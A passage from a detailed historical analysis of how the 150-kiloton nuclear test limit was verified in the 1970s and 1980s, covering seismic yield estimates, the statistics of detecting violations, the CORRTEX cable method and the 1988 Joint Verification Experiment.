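| 27 October 1984 | 140 | not measured | 233 |

With the half-size correction, all six tests appear to be about one and a half to two times the limit. The Heritage Foundation similarly described tests that still seemed to break the limit "by roughly a factor of two" even after the 1977 correction. Explosions at or near 150 kilotons would have looked this large to analysts using the panel's value.

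The two methods in the table are not independent, because Sykes and colleagues chose the correction of 0.35 to make the P-wave results agree with the surface-wave results. The estimate from P-wave frequencies had a possible error of 0.1 units. If the correction was wrong by that much, tests that appear to be at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from about 112 to 200 kilotons. These data make a long series of 300-kiloton tests very unlikely, but they cannot rule out regular tests somewhat over the limit.

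The Office of Technology Assessment found that, with a correction smaller than 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above 150 kilotons. The same method gave estimates above the limit for about as many American tests. All the Soviet estimates were within the range that would contain 90 percent of estimates if every test had been within the limit. The office concluded in 1988 that the Soviet Union was observing a yield limit, and that the best estimate of this limit was consistent with 150 kilotons.

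Some of the people behind that conclusion had also taken part in the wider dispute. Van der Vink directed the study, so his later article with Paine is not independent support for it, and Sykes sat on its advisory panel. But the panel also included scientists from both American weapons laboratories. One of the laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, had made some of the first statistical studies of the Soviet yields, and Milo Nordyke, who led its treaty verification work, told a Senate committee in February 1987 that the results were consistent with compliance. Livermore had no obvious reason to favour the Soviet Union. Von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) point out in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* that the weapons laboratories had taken a leading part in opposing limits on testing.

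The administration's finding presumably drew on all its evidence, including secret intelligence and satellite data. But a review panel of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had concluded that seismic data were the most reliable basis for estimating Soviet yields. Other evidence could strengthen a seismic case for cheating, but it was a weak substitute for one.

### Uncertainty as room to cheat

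In January and February 1987 Robert Barker, a senior Pentagon official who led the American side in talks on test limits, told two Senate committees that seismic estimates of Soviet yields were uncertain by about a factor of two. He said a test estimated at 150 kilotons might have "with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons". The 95 percent applies to the whole range from 75 to 300 kilotons, and yields near its ends are unlikely. But a senator could easily have understood Barker to mean that a 300-kiloton test would almost always pass as a legal one.

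The table shows what a factor of two means for someone planning a test. It assumes random errors, normally distributed in the logarithm of the yield.

| True yield | Chance of reading 150 or less | Chance of reading 225 or more | Chance of reading 300 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 kilotons | 50 percent | 13 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 200 kilotons | 21 percent | 37 percent | 13 percent |
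| 300 kilotons | 2.5 percent | 79 percent | 50 percent |

A 300-kiloton test thus has one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 kilotons or less and the same chance of being estimated at 600 or more. The tester cannot choose which way the error goes. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan suggested at a hearing that a 300-kiloton test might be estimated at 450. Nordyke agreed that it could, and that a would-be cheater had to take this into account.

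A country that cheats is more likely to be caught with each test above the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that the chance of two 300-kiloton tests both being measured at 150 kilotons or less is about 1 in 1,600, and for three tests about 1 in 64,000. Designers learn a limited amount from a single test, so a country that wanted to develop warheads by testing above the limit would probably need several.

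These odds are somewhat too comforting, because a test over the limit can avoid an accusation by giving any reading that a legal test could plausibly have given, even one above 150 kilotons. If the other side complains only about readings above 190 kilotons, it will miss a 300-kiloton test about one time in ten and a 200-kiloton test more than four times in ten. A single small violation is therefore much easier to get away with than a single large one. But if a country fires ten tests at 200 kilotons, the chance that all of them read below 190 is less than 1 in 3,000.

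The same scatter makes some lawful tests look illegal. Even if yield estimates are unbiased, half of the tests fired exactly at the limit will appear to exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that 20 tests at 150 kilotons would have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one reading of 225 kilotons or more. One high reading is therefore weak evidence of a violation when a country tests often and close to the limit.

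The office compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Police don't ticket a driver whose radar reading is 58.7, which corresponds to 160 kilotons, but they do above 65. By this standard, a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation. This rule works better with accurate instruments. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, only about one in 25 tests fired at the limit would produce a reading above 190. With the factor of two that officials cited, one in four would, and a government using the rule would soon accuse a country that had kept to the limit.

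A series of tests is much more informative than a single test. If the errors are random, the geometric mean of 20 readings has an uncertainty factor of about 1.17, so the mean for 20 tests at 150 kilotons would nearly always fall between 128 and 175 kilotons, and the mean for 20 tests at 200 kilotons between 171 and 234. American officials had planned to look for such patterns. In guidance from the Ford years published by the State Department, they prepared to tell the Senate that they would review each slight breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

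Averaging and the multiplication that gives 1 in 64,000 both assume that each test's error is independent of the others, so neither works when the error is systematic. For Soviet tests, much of the error was shared, since the Office of Technology Assessment itself attributed most of the uncertainty near 150 kilotons to the bias between the sites. If American analysts had made the bias correction 0.1 units too large, they would have estimated a 200-kiloton test at about 150 kilotons on average, and further tests would not have revealed the mistake.

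The Soviet Union could have exploited such an error only if American analysts were underestimating its yields and its own planners knew or believed this. Washington kept its formula secret, so the planners would have had to guess the size of the error. They would also have had to expect American estimates from surface waves and Lg waves to be too low as well. Even then, the room for cheating was limited. For a 300-kiloton test to be measured at 150, the analysts would have had to over-correct by about 0.24 magnitude units, or two-thirds of the bias itself. The panel in 1977 had erred in the other direction, by correcting too little.

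In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, defended the finding of a likely Soviet violation before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. His prepared statement cited "the totality of evidence". When the committee asked him to explain the reasoning, he said that the aim was to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt and that "right now we don't have that", adding, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". Van der Vink and Paine, who quote the exchange, object that he had practically treated uncertainty as evidence of cheating. An unprepared answer may not do justice to the full case, but they are right about the answer itself. A measurement too poor to establish compliance leaves the question open, and showing that a violation is likely takes further evidence.

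### How much precision is enough

The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted an uncertainty of a factor of two, partly because they saw little military advantage in a single oversized test. Their standard was looser than it sounds today, because in 1974 "factor of two" described the range that contains 90 percent of estimates, rather than the 95 percent used now. At the 95 percent level, the same uncertainty would be a factor of about 2.3 by the usual formula, or about 2.5 according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

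Barker argued that a Soviet test at 300 to 450 kilotons could "no longer be dismissed as having little military significance". Soviet missile warheads had become much smaller since 1974, and most of those on intercontinental missiles now had yields of around 500 kilotons, so such a test would come close to the full yield of a modern warhead. He added that the existing treaty could not stop the Soviet Union from carrying out such tests, "at least occasionally".

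This is a reasonable argument for better measurements, whether or not the finding on past tests is right. How precise the measurements must be depends on what a country could gain by exceeding the limit. A factor-of-two uncertainty spans 50 to 200 kilotons around a 100-kiloton limit, but only 0.5 to 2 kilotons around a 1-kiloton limit. If designers learn something important from tests between 150 and 300 kilotons, an error that seemed harmless in 1974 could matter in 1987.

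The Heritage Foundation thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union would have deployed the megaton-range warheads on its new SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 missiles without testing well above 150 kilotons, and it expected the next generation of warheads to create the same incentive to exceed the limit. Van der Vink and Paine answer that both countries had almost two years between signing the treaty and observing its limit. The United States used that time to test prototypes with roughly two to seven times the permitted yield, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, testified that American analysts normally assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. The Heritage Foundation itself complained that the United States had to rely on warhead designs from before the limit, and Soviet designers could have done the same. Better ways of predicting a warhead's full yield from a smaller test had further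 reduced the need to cheat.

By 1987 the administration was asking for accuracy within a factor of 1.3. It claimed this accuracy for CORRTEX, a technique that uses a cable buried near the explosion to measure the shock wave, and proposed using it for every test above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that many people believed the government had made 1.3 the standard only because its preferred system could achieve it. The office objected to setting the standard this way, whether in 1974 or in 1987. It thought a government should first decide how much protection it needs against cheating, then ask which instruments can provide it.

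Comparing only the factors 1.3 and 2 also makes it hard to judge how much the methods differ. For an explosion measured at 150 kilotons, a factor of 1.3 gives a range of 115 to 195 at 95 percent confidence. A method with a factor of 1.5 gives almost the same range at 80 percent confidence, and one with a factor of two does so at 50 percent. The office regarded 95 percent as a convention that made methods easy to compare, and warned against using it to define adequate verification. An overestimate can cause a false accusation, but only an underestimate can hide a violation of a yield limit, so a 95 percent range leaves a 2.5 percent chance of missing a yield above its upper end.

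The two camps also disagreed about nuclear testing itself, which better measurements could not settle. Von Hippel and colleagues, who wanted a much lower limit, observed that opponents of a test ban had argued mainly about verification for more than two decades, then began to stress the need for new and reliable weapons as monitoring improved. Van der Vink and Paine accuse officials of misrepresenting the uncertainty to delay a complete ban. The official statements they quote support the charge that officials explained the uncertainty badly, but are weaker evidence of intent, because Barker's argument about smaller warheads gives a security reason for wanting more precision. The Heritage Foundation opposed ratification even if Moscow accepted effective verification, because it wanted the United States to test at higher yields.

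In July 1987 Soviet negotiators offered to let American scientists measure tests in Kazakhstan with both CORRTEX and seismic instruments. The Office of Technology Assessment saw the offer as a nontechnical argument that the Soviet Union had complied with the limit. Analysts could use an explosion of known yield to recalculate the yield of every earlier test at the site from existing seismic records, so if the Soviet Union had been breaking the limit for a decade, it would have been helping to expose its own violations.

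## Measuring the shock wave at the test site

In March 1986 Reagan proposed CORRTEX to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to examine it. His statement (Reagan Library, 1986) called it a hydrodynamic technique. Hydrodynamic methods follow the shock wave in the first few thousandths of a second, while the rock around the explosion still behaves like a fluid. The hot mantle under Nevada doesn't affect these measurements, and neither does anything else between the test site and a distant seismometer. But the testing country has to let foreigners put a cable about ten metres from its bomb.

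### The three stages of the shock wave

Within about a microsecond, the temperature inside the device reaches ten million degrees. The device and the nearest rock vaporise into a bubble of gas at hundreds of millions of atmospheres. The bubble expands and drives a shock wave outwards. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) divides what follows into three stages.

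In the strong-shock stage, the front travels much faster than sound in the rock and compresses the rock almost to its minimum volume, which for granite is about a third of the original. For a 150-kiloton explosion in granite, this stage ends when the front is about 5 metres from the centre. In the transition stage, the front slows down and the properties of the rock affect it more. The plastic-wave stage begins at about 30 metres, where the front has slowed almost to the lowest speed at which a wave can still make the rock flow. Soon afterwards, the strength of the rock begins to matter and the rock stops behaving like a fluid. The wave eventually turns into seismic waves, which typically carry less than 5 percent of the explosion's energy.

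The shock front of a larger explosion is further out at any given moment. In the same rock, distances and times both grow roughly as the cube root of the yield, so an analyst who knows how far the front had travelled at a given time can work out the yield.

American analysts measured the shock wave in its transition stage. The strong-shock stage would be ideal because, in theory, the radius of a shock from a very small source then grows as time to the power 0.4 in any rock. But a real device sits in a canister that can be 15 metres long, in a hole up to 3 metres wide, and a wave only 5 metres out is still affected by the source. For a 150-kiloton test, the standard American method needs readings from about 11 to 24 metres. A cable in a satellite hole ten metres from the device covers that whole range, while one 30 metres away is too far to record any of it.

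### How CORRTEX follows the front

CORRTEX stands for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. Before the test, a crew lowers an electrical cable down the satellite hole to below the depth of the device. A recorder at the surface, which the 1987 *Science* article *Test ban compliance* describes as suitcase-sized, keeps sending electrical pulses down the cable. When the shock front arrives, it crushes the cable and short-circuits it, and later pulses reflect back from that point. The pulses travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the time each takes to return gives the length of cable still intact.

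The recorder sends a pulse every 10 to 90 microseconds and stores up to 4,000 readings. SLIFER, an older technique used in the 1960s and 1970s, included the cable in an oscillating circuit whose frequency changed as the cable got shorter.

The analyst then converts cable length into shock radius with Pythagoras's theorem:

R² = d² + h²

R is the radius of the front, d is the distance between the device and the satellite hole, and h is the distance from where the cable was first crushed to where it is being crushed now. If d is 10 metres and h is 11.3 metres, R is 15.1 metres.

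Knowing exactly where the cable lies hundreds of metres underground is usually harder than timing the signal, for which Lamb gives a typical uncertainty of half a billionth of a second, or about 5 centimetres of cable. If the cable snakes about in its hole, the shock crushes a length of cable greater than the distance it has travelled, and the yield estimate comes out too high. Crews can correct for this by putting loops in the cable at known depths, which show up in the record as sudden drops in length.

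The first moments are also hard to measure. The front touches the cable at its nearest point, and the crushing point then moves along the cable faster than the front is moving. Lamb, Sullivan and colleagues (1992) calculated in *Hydrodynamic Methods for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* that with a 100-kiloton explosion ten metres away, the crushing point can move 1.4 metres between pulses. The analyst needs the point of first crush because it marks the depth of the explosion, which the visiting team may not otherwise know to within several metres. Several cables with staggered pulses would locate this point more accurately.

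### From radius to yield

To turn the readings into a yield, American analysts used an equation known as the Los Alamos formula:

R = a W^(1/3) (t / W^(1/3))^b

R is the radius in metres, W the yield in kilotons and t the time since the explosion in milliseconds. Lamb uses a = 6.29 and b = 0.475.

For 150 kilotons, W^(1/3) is 5.31. One millisecond after the explosion, t / W^(1/3) is 0.188, and raising that to the power 0.475 gives 0.452. The radius is then 6.29 × 5.31 × 0.452, or about 15.1 metres.

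The analyst has to work in the other direction, from radius to yield. Collecting the powers of W gives

R = a t^b W^((1 − b)/3)

With b = 0.475, the exponent of W is 0.175, so at a fixed time the yield varies as R to the power 1/0.175, or about 5.7. A small error in the radius therefore causes a large error in the yield. Near 15.1 metres, each metre of error changes the estimate by about 57 kilotons. If the front is actually at 15.1 metres, measuring it at 16.1 gives an estimate of 216 kilotons, and measuring it at 14.1 gives 101.

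A surveying mistake has a similar effect. Suppose the satellite hole is 10 metres from the device but surveyors record the distance as 11. The calculated radius rises from 15.1 to 15.8 metres, and a lawful 150-kiloton test appears to be about 193 kilotons.

### The insensitive interval

American scientists found by experience that one pair of constants worked in different rocks, even though the rock affects how fast the front moves in the transition stage. When they compared explosions of equal yield in different rocks, the curves of radius against time crossed. For 100 kilotons in quartz and in wet tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, the curves cross at about 1.6 milliseconds. Around the crossing, the radius depends strongly on the yield and only weakly on the rock.

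Lamb calls this stretch the insensitive interval and puts it at 0.1 to 0.5 times W^(1/3) milliseconds after the explosion. At 150 kilotons, that is from 0.53 to 2.7 milliseconds.

The State Department said the rock has little influence because the measurements are made in the "strong shock" region. Lamb calls this a common misconception. During the interval the shock is no longer strong, and the exponent that fits the data is 0.475, well above the 0.4 that theory gives for a strong shock. The formula is a curve fitted to past tests, nearly all in Nevada and mostly in silicate rocks. Lamb and colleagues later traced the crossing to a correlation among the properties that determine how silicates compress, and found a similar correlation in carbonates such as limestone. That partly explains the interval, but a rock that does not follow the correlation may have no such interval, or may have it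 at a different time.

The yield estimate for Piledriver, a 62-kiloton test in granite, depended on which data were used. Lamb applied the formula to the test's SLIFER record, where each reading of radius and time gives a separate estimate of the yield. The estimates started too high, settled between about 50 and 70 kilotons, then rose again as the shock front's motion departed from the formula's curve. The average inside the insensitive interval, from 0.4 to 2 milliseconds, was very close to 62 kilotons. Averaging the whole record would have given a larger yield.

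The right interval depends on the yield, which the analyst is trying to find. One solution is to guess a yield, calculate the interval, estimate a new yield from the data inside it, and repeat until the answer stops changing. According to Lamb and colleagues, analysts often picked the data by eye. Pound and Kent (1990), in *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-Shock Algorithm*, wrote a program to pick the interval instead, and their yields were typically within 1 percent of those from earlier, hand-picked intervals. Picking by eye therefore seems to have introduced little error when the records were good.

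The choice of constants can change the yield estimate more. Keeping b at 0.475, Pound and Kent found a best value for a of 6.085, about 3 percent below the 6.29 that Lamb used. Because of the power of 5.7, using the lower value raises every yield estimate by 21 percent. Two governments with the same cable record could disagree over whether a test was legal simply because they had fitted the formula to different sets of past explosions.

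### What can distort the reading

The formula assumes a spherical shock wave, but a long canister can produce one that is closer to a cylinder at first. The cable then registers only part of the yield. Two devices fired together can have the same effect. This error would help a cheater because it makes an explosion look smaller than it was. Energy can also travel along the pipes that carry radiation from the device to measuring instruments, and crush a cable before the shock through the rock arrives. This problem is common when the cable runs down the same hole as the device, and a satellite hole reduces it. Tests in tunnels can produce more complicated patterns.

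The yield estimate is somewhat uncertain even for a perfectly spherical explosion, because the mass and materials of the device and its canister affect how much energy goes into the shock. Lamb and colleagues cite simulations by Moran and Goldwire in which this effect alone shifted the estimated yield by up to 20 percent. The visiting team is unlikely to know what is in the canister.

In hard rock such as granite, the shock can split in two as it weakens, with a faster elastic wave traveling ahead of the main one. This elastic wave has a pressure of about 40,000 atmospheres, enough to crush the strongest cables American engineers had tried. An analyst who mistakes it for the main wave will overestimate the yield.

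The rock can also be unfamiliar to the analyst. Old stream beds in Nevada's loose sediments have occasionally produced records that nobody could explain. The Soviet test site on Novaya Zemlya has frozen carbonate rock that may contain natural cavities, and American scientists had never measured a test there. Analysts who have data from an earlier explosion of known yield in the same rock can compare the two records directly instead of using the formula, but they may not have such data for a foreign site.

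All these difficulties grow as the yield falls, because the insensitive interval moves closer to the device. The table uses the Los Alamos formula and Lamb's interval. Its last column gives the overestimate at the start of the interval if the front appears 10 centimetres further out than it is.

| Yield | Insensitive interval | Radius of the front | Overestimate from a 10-centimetre error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
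| 1 kiloton | 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds | 2.1 to 4.5 metres | 30 percent |
| 10 kilotons | 0.22 to 1.1 | 4.5 to 9.7 | 13 percent |
| 50 kilotons | 0.37 to 1.8 | 7.8 to 17 | 8 percent |
| 150 kilotons | 0.53 to 2.7 | 11 to 24 | 5 percent |

For tests of 1 to 10 kilotons, a crew would have to drill a hole about 250 metres deep and keep it within 2 to 5 metres of the device, which was at or beyond the limit of drilling technology in 1988. Small tests are also often in soft ground, where the formula works badly. In one low-yield test in loose sediment, the estimates ranged from 30 to 82 percent of the true yield and averaged about 60 percent inside the interval. They did not form a U, which would at least have warned the analyst that something was wrong. Lamb concluded that nobody could yet use the method with confidence to enforce a limit below several tens of kilotons.

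### How accurate it was

The State Department said that, for Nevada tests above 50 kilotons, hydrodynamic estimates fell within 15 percent of the yields found by chemical analysis of the debris, at 95 percent confidence. The accuracy it claimed for Kazakhstan, within a factor of 1.3, was a forecast. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers New Plan on A-Tests* cites an administration official who said that at least 100 tests had been used to check CORRTEX's accuracy.

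Those tests supported the claim less than they appear to. In about 100 of them, the cable ran down the same hole as the device. Lamb knew of only a few CORRTEX measurements from a satellite hole, the arrangement the United States was proposing to the Soviet Union. The data were also secret, so independent scientists could not check the claim. Lamb, who also supplied the analysis behind the Office of Technology Assessment's account of the method, found no sign that anyone had done a comprehensive review.

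In a study for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Pound and Kent took 43 American tests from 1962 to 1983, all above 40 kilotons, and found the value of the formula's parameter *a* that best matched each test's official yield. They used the spread of those values to measure how well a single formula fits different explosions, then combined that spread with an uncertainty of 18.5 centimetres in the position of the shock front. This gave a yield uncertainty of about 26 percent above 40 kilotons, compared with about 20 percent in two earlier studies by other analysts. The uncertainty rose to 33 percent at 10 kilotons and 57 percent at 1 kiloton.

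The 26 percent figure is probably too high for the data behind it. Pound and Kent calculated nine yields from low, middle and high values of a and R, with the low and high values at the ends of 95 percent ranges. They then measured the spread as if all nine yields were equally likely, which gives the extreme values far too much weight. If the errors in a and R instead follow normal distributions with the same ranges, 95 percent of estimates fall within a factor of about 1.17 to 1.19 of the true yield for tests between 40 and 150 kilotons. That is close to the earlier studies' estimates and not far from the State Department's 15 percent.

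However, the data favored the method. Every record had usable readings in the insensitive interval, and 25 of the 43 tests were in the same kind of rock, water-saturated tuff. Some of the official yields were based partly on hydrodynamic measurements, so the comparison was not fully independent. Pound and Kent also assumed a spherical shock wave.

An inspector in Kazakhstan would have known less than an American analyst in Nevada. Adding an independent error of 20 percent for the unknown contents of the canister brings the combined factor to about 1.28. This makes the official figure of 1.3 plausible, as long as Kazakh rock behaved like the rocks used to derive the formula. Before the 1988 experiment, no American had checked this assumption with a cable at the site.

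### Is it a direct measurement?

Supporters of CORRTEX often called it a direct measurement. The New York Times (1986) described a cable that would "take direct measurements of a nuclear blast", but also reported strong disagreement among government experts about the proposal. A White House statement of August 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988) called CORRTEX "a direct hydrodynamic yield measurement system" and the most accurate technique available. In Senate hearings in 1987, one official said the method was free of bias.

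The argument for measuring at the test site has some force, because the cable responds within three milliseconds and less than 30 metres from the device, when the shock wave has crossed only rock that the inspectors can sample. Seismologists have to correct for the effect of thousands of kilometres of the Earth's interior, and the American government had been getting that correction wrong for ten years.

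Lamb replied that the two methods are not scientifically different in kind. In both, the explosion produces a signal that travels through rock to a sensor some distance away. Neither sensor measures yield directly, so an analyst needs a model to convert the signal into kilotons. The important factors are how the signal varies with yield, how well scientists understand its path, and how precisely the sensor works. Lamb and colleagues point out that a cable avoids the seismic bias between Nevada and Kazakhstan but can have systematic errors of its own.

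Lamb is right about this, and the Los Alamos formula is a good example. Like the original seismic curve, it was fitted mostly to explosions in Nevada and then proposed by American officials for use in Kazakhstan. In Pound and Kent's data, the parameter *a* was slightly higher for the one granite test than the average for all rocks. With the average value, the formula would overestimate that test's yield by about 13 percent. A single test proves little, but most Soviet tests were in hard rock, so a similar error would again have made them look too large.

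This error would still have been much smaller than the seismic one, which could make a 150-kiloton test appear to exceed 400 kilotons. Inspectors could also check for it by sampling the rock, because the rock that matters lies within about 50 metres of the device. The method's advantage is the shorter path through the rock, and calling it "direct" is misleading.

The two methods also have different sources of error. A canister or an unfilled cavity can distort the shock wave near the cable but has less effect on the seismic estimate for a large test. The temperature of the mantle affects the seismic estimate but not the cable measurement. Lamb and colleagues concluded that combining the two methods would give a better estimate than either alone.

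### Access and secrecy

Unlike a seismologist, a CORRTEX team needs the help of the testing country at almost every step. The host has to announce the test well in advance and let the visitors stay at the site for about ten weeks, while crews drill the holes and install the device. The visitors need rock samples and accurate surveys of both holes. They also have to check the size of the canister, watch the crew lower it and fill the hole, and make sure that no pipe or cavity will distort the shock. The protocol to the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 had already allowed hydrodynamic measurements of groups of civil explosions with a planned total above 150 kilotons.

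The visitors can learn something about the weapon from each of these steps. They see how the other country prepares a test. The outside of a canister can reveal part of the design, especially in tests of directed-energy weapons, which were meant to channel a nuclear explosion's energy in one direction and needed large, complicated instruments.

The cable can also pick up secret information about the nuclear device. A nuclear explosion gives off an electromagnetic pulse, and the CORRTEX recorder uses its arrival to mark the start of the explosion. A detailed recording of the pulse would reveal the device's design and how well it worked. American engineers therefore built the recorder so that it would not capture this information, and the United States could insist on the same for Soviet equipment in Nevada. Lamb also suggested placing the recorders inside Faraday cages, metal enclosures that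 block electromagnetic signals. The 1990 rules later required protective devices in the cables.

Chemical analysis of the debris usually measures yield more accurately than a cable does, but it can expose much more about the weapon and may require knowledge of the design, so governments did not usually consider it for monitoring treaties. With CORRTEX, the host can keep the contents of the canister secret if both sides accept the extra uncertainty. The host must also accept limits on the size of the canister, which restrict the tests it can carry out. The American weapons laboratories judged those limits manageable for the next several years, and the government concluded that it could safely receive Soviet inspectors in Nevada.

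The method works only for tests that a country declares, because a cable has to be in place within metres of the device before the explosion. Lord Trefgarne, a British defence minister, told Parliament in May 1986 that CORRTEX was significantly more accurate than seismic methods but, for this reason, irrelevant to a complete test ban (Hansard, 1986). Countries still needed seismometers and other remote sensors to detect secret tests. Lamb pointed out that a country could avoid measurement more simply if the new rules covered only weapon tests. It could call a test a peaceful explosion of 150 kilotons or less, for which the 1976 protocol would not allow a cable.

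Lamb suggested using the cable on a few explosions at each site, rather than on every large test, to calibrate the seismic estimates. The Office of Technology Assessment expected calibrated seismology to be about as accurate as CORRTEX, and seismology would not require foreign teams at the site for every later test. But any error in the cable measurements would carry over to the seismic yield estimates.

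## The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

In the summer of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions at the test site, in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment (JVE). The Americans fired a device in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviets fired one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured each explosion's yield using seismic records and sensing cables buried within metres of the device. The experiment gave American officials the first yield measurement made by their own people at the Kazakh site.

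### Agreeing on the experiment

Talks on nuclear testing had restarted in the summer of 1986. The Soviet delegation wanted to rely on seismology and negotiate a complete test ban, while the Americans wanted CORRTEX. Don Eilers, a Los Alamos scientist who had worked on CORRTEX since 1975, was one of the American delegates. In *Side-by-Side as Equals*, a round-table discussion published in Los Alamos Science in 1996, he recalled a year and a half of two-week sessions in which the two sides did little but "look at one another across the table".

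According to Lamb, the Soviet Union suggested in April 1987 that the two countries compare their methods in experiments at both test sites. Eilers, however, said that Robert Barker, who led the American delegation, traced the idea to a conversation over tea in Washington. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House also called the experiment "the result of a U.S. initiative". Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to the experiment at their Washington summit in December 1987.

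In January 1988, twenty testing experts from each country visited the other's test site. The Americans were the first to visit a Soviet test site. They landed at Semipalatinsk in a snowstorm and found armed guards around their hotel. The Soviets who came to Nevada admired a drill bit ten feet across, because at home they could drill holes only three feet wide. Crews began drilling for the experiment in March.

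The two governments signed the agreement at the Moscow summit on 31 May 1988. With its annex, it ran to 105 single-spaced pages. According to Sykes, it set the yield of each explosion between 100 and 150 kilotons. Each country could run cables down both the satellite hole and the emplacement hole, which held the device. Each could also use recordings from its own national network and from five seismic stations that the other had designated.

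On 28 June each government gave the other records of five high-yield tests it had conducted from 1978 to 1987. The records included the readings from the five stations, the geology of the sites and the yields. More than two months before the explosion in Kazakhstan, the Americans thus had the calibration data promised in 1974.

The visitors also needed to know how the local rock behaves under a shock. In the procedure Eilers described, scientists took rock from the point of the explosion, measured its response to shock waves in the laboratory, built a model of the rock and then simulated the explosion. This method relies less on past tests in Nevada than the Los Alamos formula does. John Shaner, a shock-wave physicist at Los Alamos, recalled some worry that the two countries' measurements and models would differ too much for them to agree on a yield. The teams' first laboratory results matched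 well when they compared them in Nevada in July.

The experiment was partly a rehearsal. Sig Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, said its purpose was to show that each side could use its method effectively at the other's site without unduly interfering with the test. Part of this was protecting classified information. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, shipped two oscilloscopes to Nevada that were fast enough to record classified details of the device's performance, which the agreement did not allow. Eilers thought Mikhailov had sent them to shake people up and to show that Soviet technology was good.

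### No independent yield to compare with

To find out how accurate a measuring method is, an experimenter needs the right answer from another source. The Soviets had first suggested that each country supply the device for the explosion at the other's site. American designers would then have known roughly what yield to expect from their own bomb in Kazakhstan, and could have compared both the cable and the seismic estimates with that figure. The predicted yield would not have been exact, but its errors would not have depended on Kazakh rock or the temperature of the mantle.

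In the end each country fired its own device, so the visitors had no independent figure for the yield. The two sides agreed to treat the estimate from the cable in the emplacement hole as the true yield for the experiment.

This was a weak standard because the cable was one of the instruments being tested. Both cables responded to the same canister and to shock waves in much the same rock. If the canister put an unusually small share of the energy into the shock, both readings could be too low and still agree. Pipes from the device also disturb a cable most in the emplacement hole, though American scientists had far more experience with cables there than in satellite holes.

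The experiment could therefore show whether the cable measurements agreed with each other and with the seismic estimates, but not how far they all were from the true yields.

### Kearsarge, 17 August

The Americans code-named their explosion Kearsarge. Hecker recalled that a yield far above the 150-kiloton limit would have been an international embarrassment, and Eilers said the scientists wanted both yields well below the limit so that nobody could complain of a violation.

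All the public figures for Kearsarge come from press reports. The planned yield was about 140 kilotons. The Washington Post reported on 8 September that CORRTEX had given between 155 and 163 kilotons, and van der Vink and Paine presume that the two numbers came from the two holes. Data from the American seismic network reportedly indicated 140. The Soviet news agency TASS, under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'", reported that Soviet seismic stations had also measured 140.

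The State Department announced that the explosion conformed to the limit, and the chief American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, said the yield was "clearly below" it. But if the press figures are right and each came from a different hole, the reading that counted as the true yield under the experiment's own rule was above 150 kilotons, whichever hole it came from. Robinson must have trusted some other evidence more than the cable reading. Whether the test exceeded the limit mattered little legally, because an unintended excess of 9 percent would probably have passed as one of the slight breaches that the two countries had agreed to tolerate.

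The State Department claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within 15 percent in Nevada and to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites. Whether the CORRTEX results were surprising depends on which claim one applies. The table shows what each claim implies if the true yield was 140 kilotons and errors in the logarithm of the yield are normally distributed.

| Claimed uncertainty | Range of 95 percent of estimates | Chance of 155 or more | Chance of 163 or more |
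| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor of 1.15 (Nevada) | 122 to 161 kilotons | 8 percent | 1.6 percent |
| Factor of 1.3 (Soviet sites) | 108 to 182 kilotons | 22 percent | 13 percent |

Both results were unremarkable by the standard for Soviet sites. But Kearsarge was in Nevada, where American scientists had developed the method and claimed the smaller error. Lamb had slightly different press figures, one just above 150 kilotons and the other just above 160. He calculated that the chance of a single estimate above 160 was about one in 40, and the chance of both results together was about one in 300.

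One in 300 understates the chance, because it assumes that the two cables' errors were independent. If the cables shared most of their error, the chance of both results would be much closer to one in 40. That is still low enough to suggest that something other than bad luck was involved.

The explosion may have been larger than planned. For a true yield of 150 kilotons, an uncertainty factor of 1.15 gives a range of 130 to 173, which easily includes both readings. Alternatively, CORRTEX may have been less accurate in Nevada than the State Department claimed. The seismic estimates of 140 kilotons were too imprecise to show which explanation was right. Even the combined seismic method that the Pentagon had tried in Nevada had an uncertainty factor of 1.33, so a reading of 140 could come from any yield between about 105 and 186 kilotons. TASS was wrong to treat that reading as proof that CORRTEX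 had failed.

The US Department of Energy reportedly decided to analyse the radioactive debris as well. That analysis, with an error of about 10 percent, would have largely settled the matter. Five years later, Van der Vink and Paine still had only the figures reported in the press.

### Shagan, 14 September

The Soviet explosion was code-named Shagan after the Shagan River area, where it took place. The New York Times reported on 30 October that, from on-site measurements, the American team had put the yield at 115 kilotons and the Soviet team at 122. The two figures differ by about 6 percent.

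Seismologists soon produced estimates to compare with these. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) combined P waves and surface waves and got 113 kilotons. Ringdal and Marshall used P waves and Lg waves, with the 1965 Soviet reservoir explosion as their standard, and got 113 to 117 kilotons. Both teams already knew the reported cable results, but Sykes and Ekstrom had little room to adjust their answer because they used conversion formulas they had derived before the experiment.

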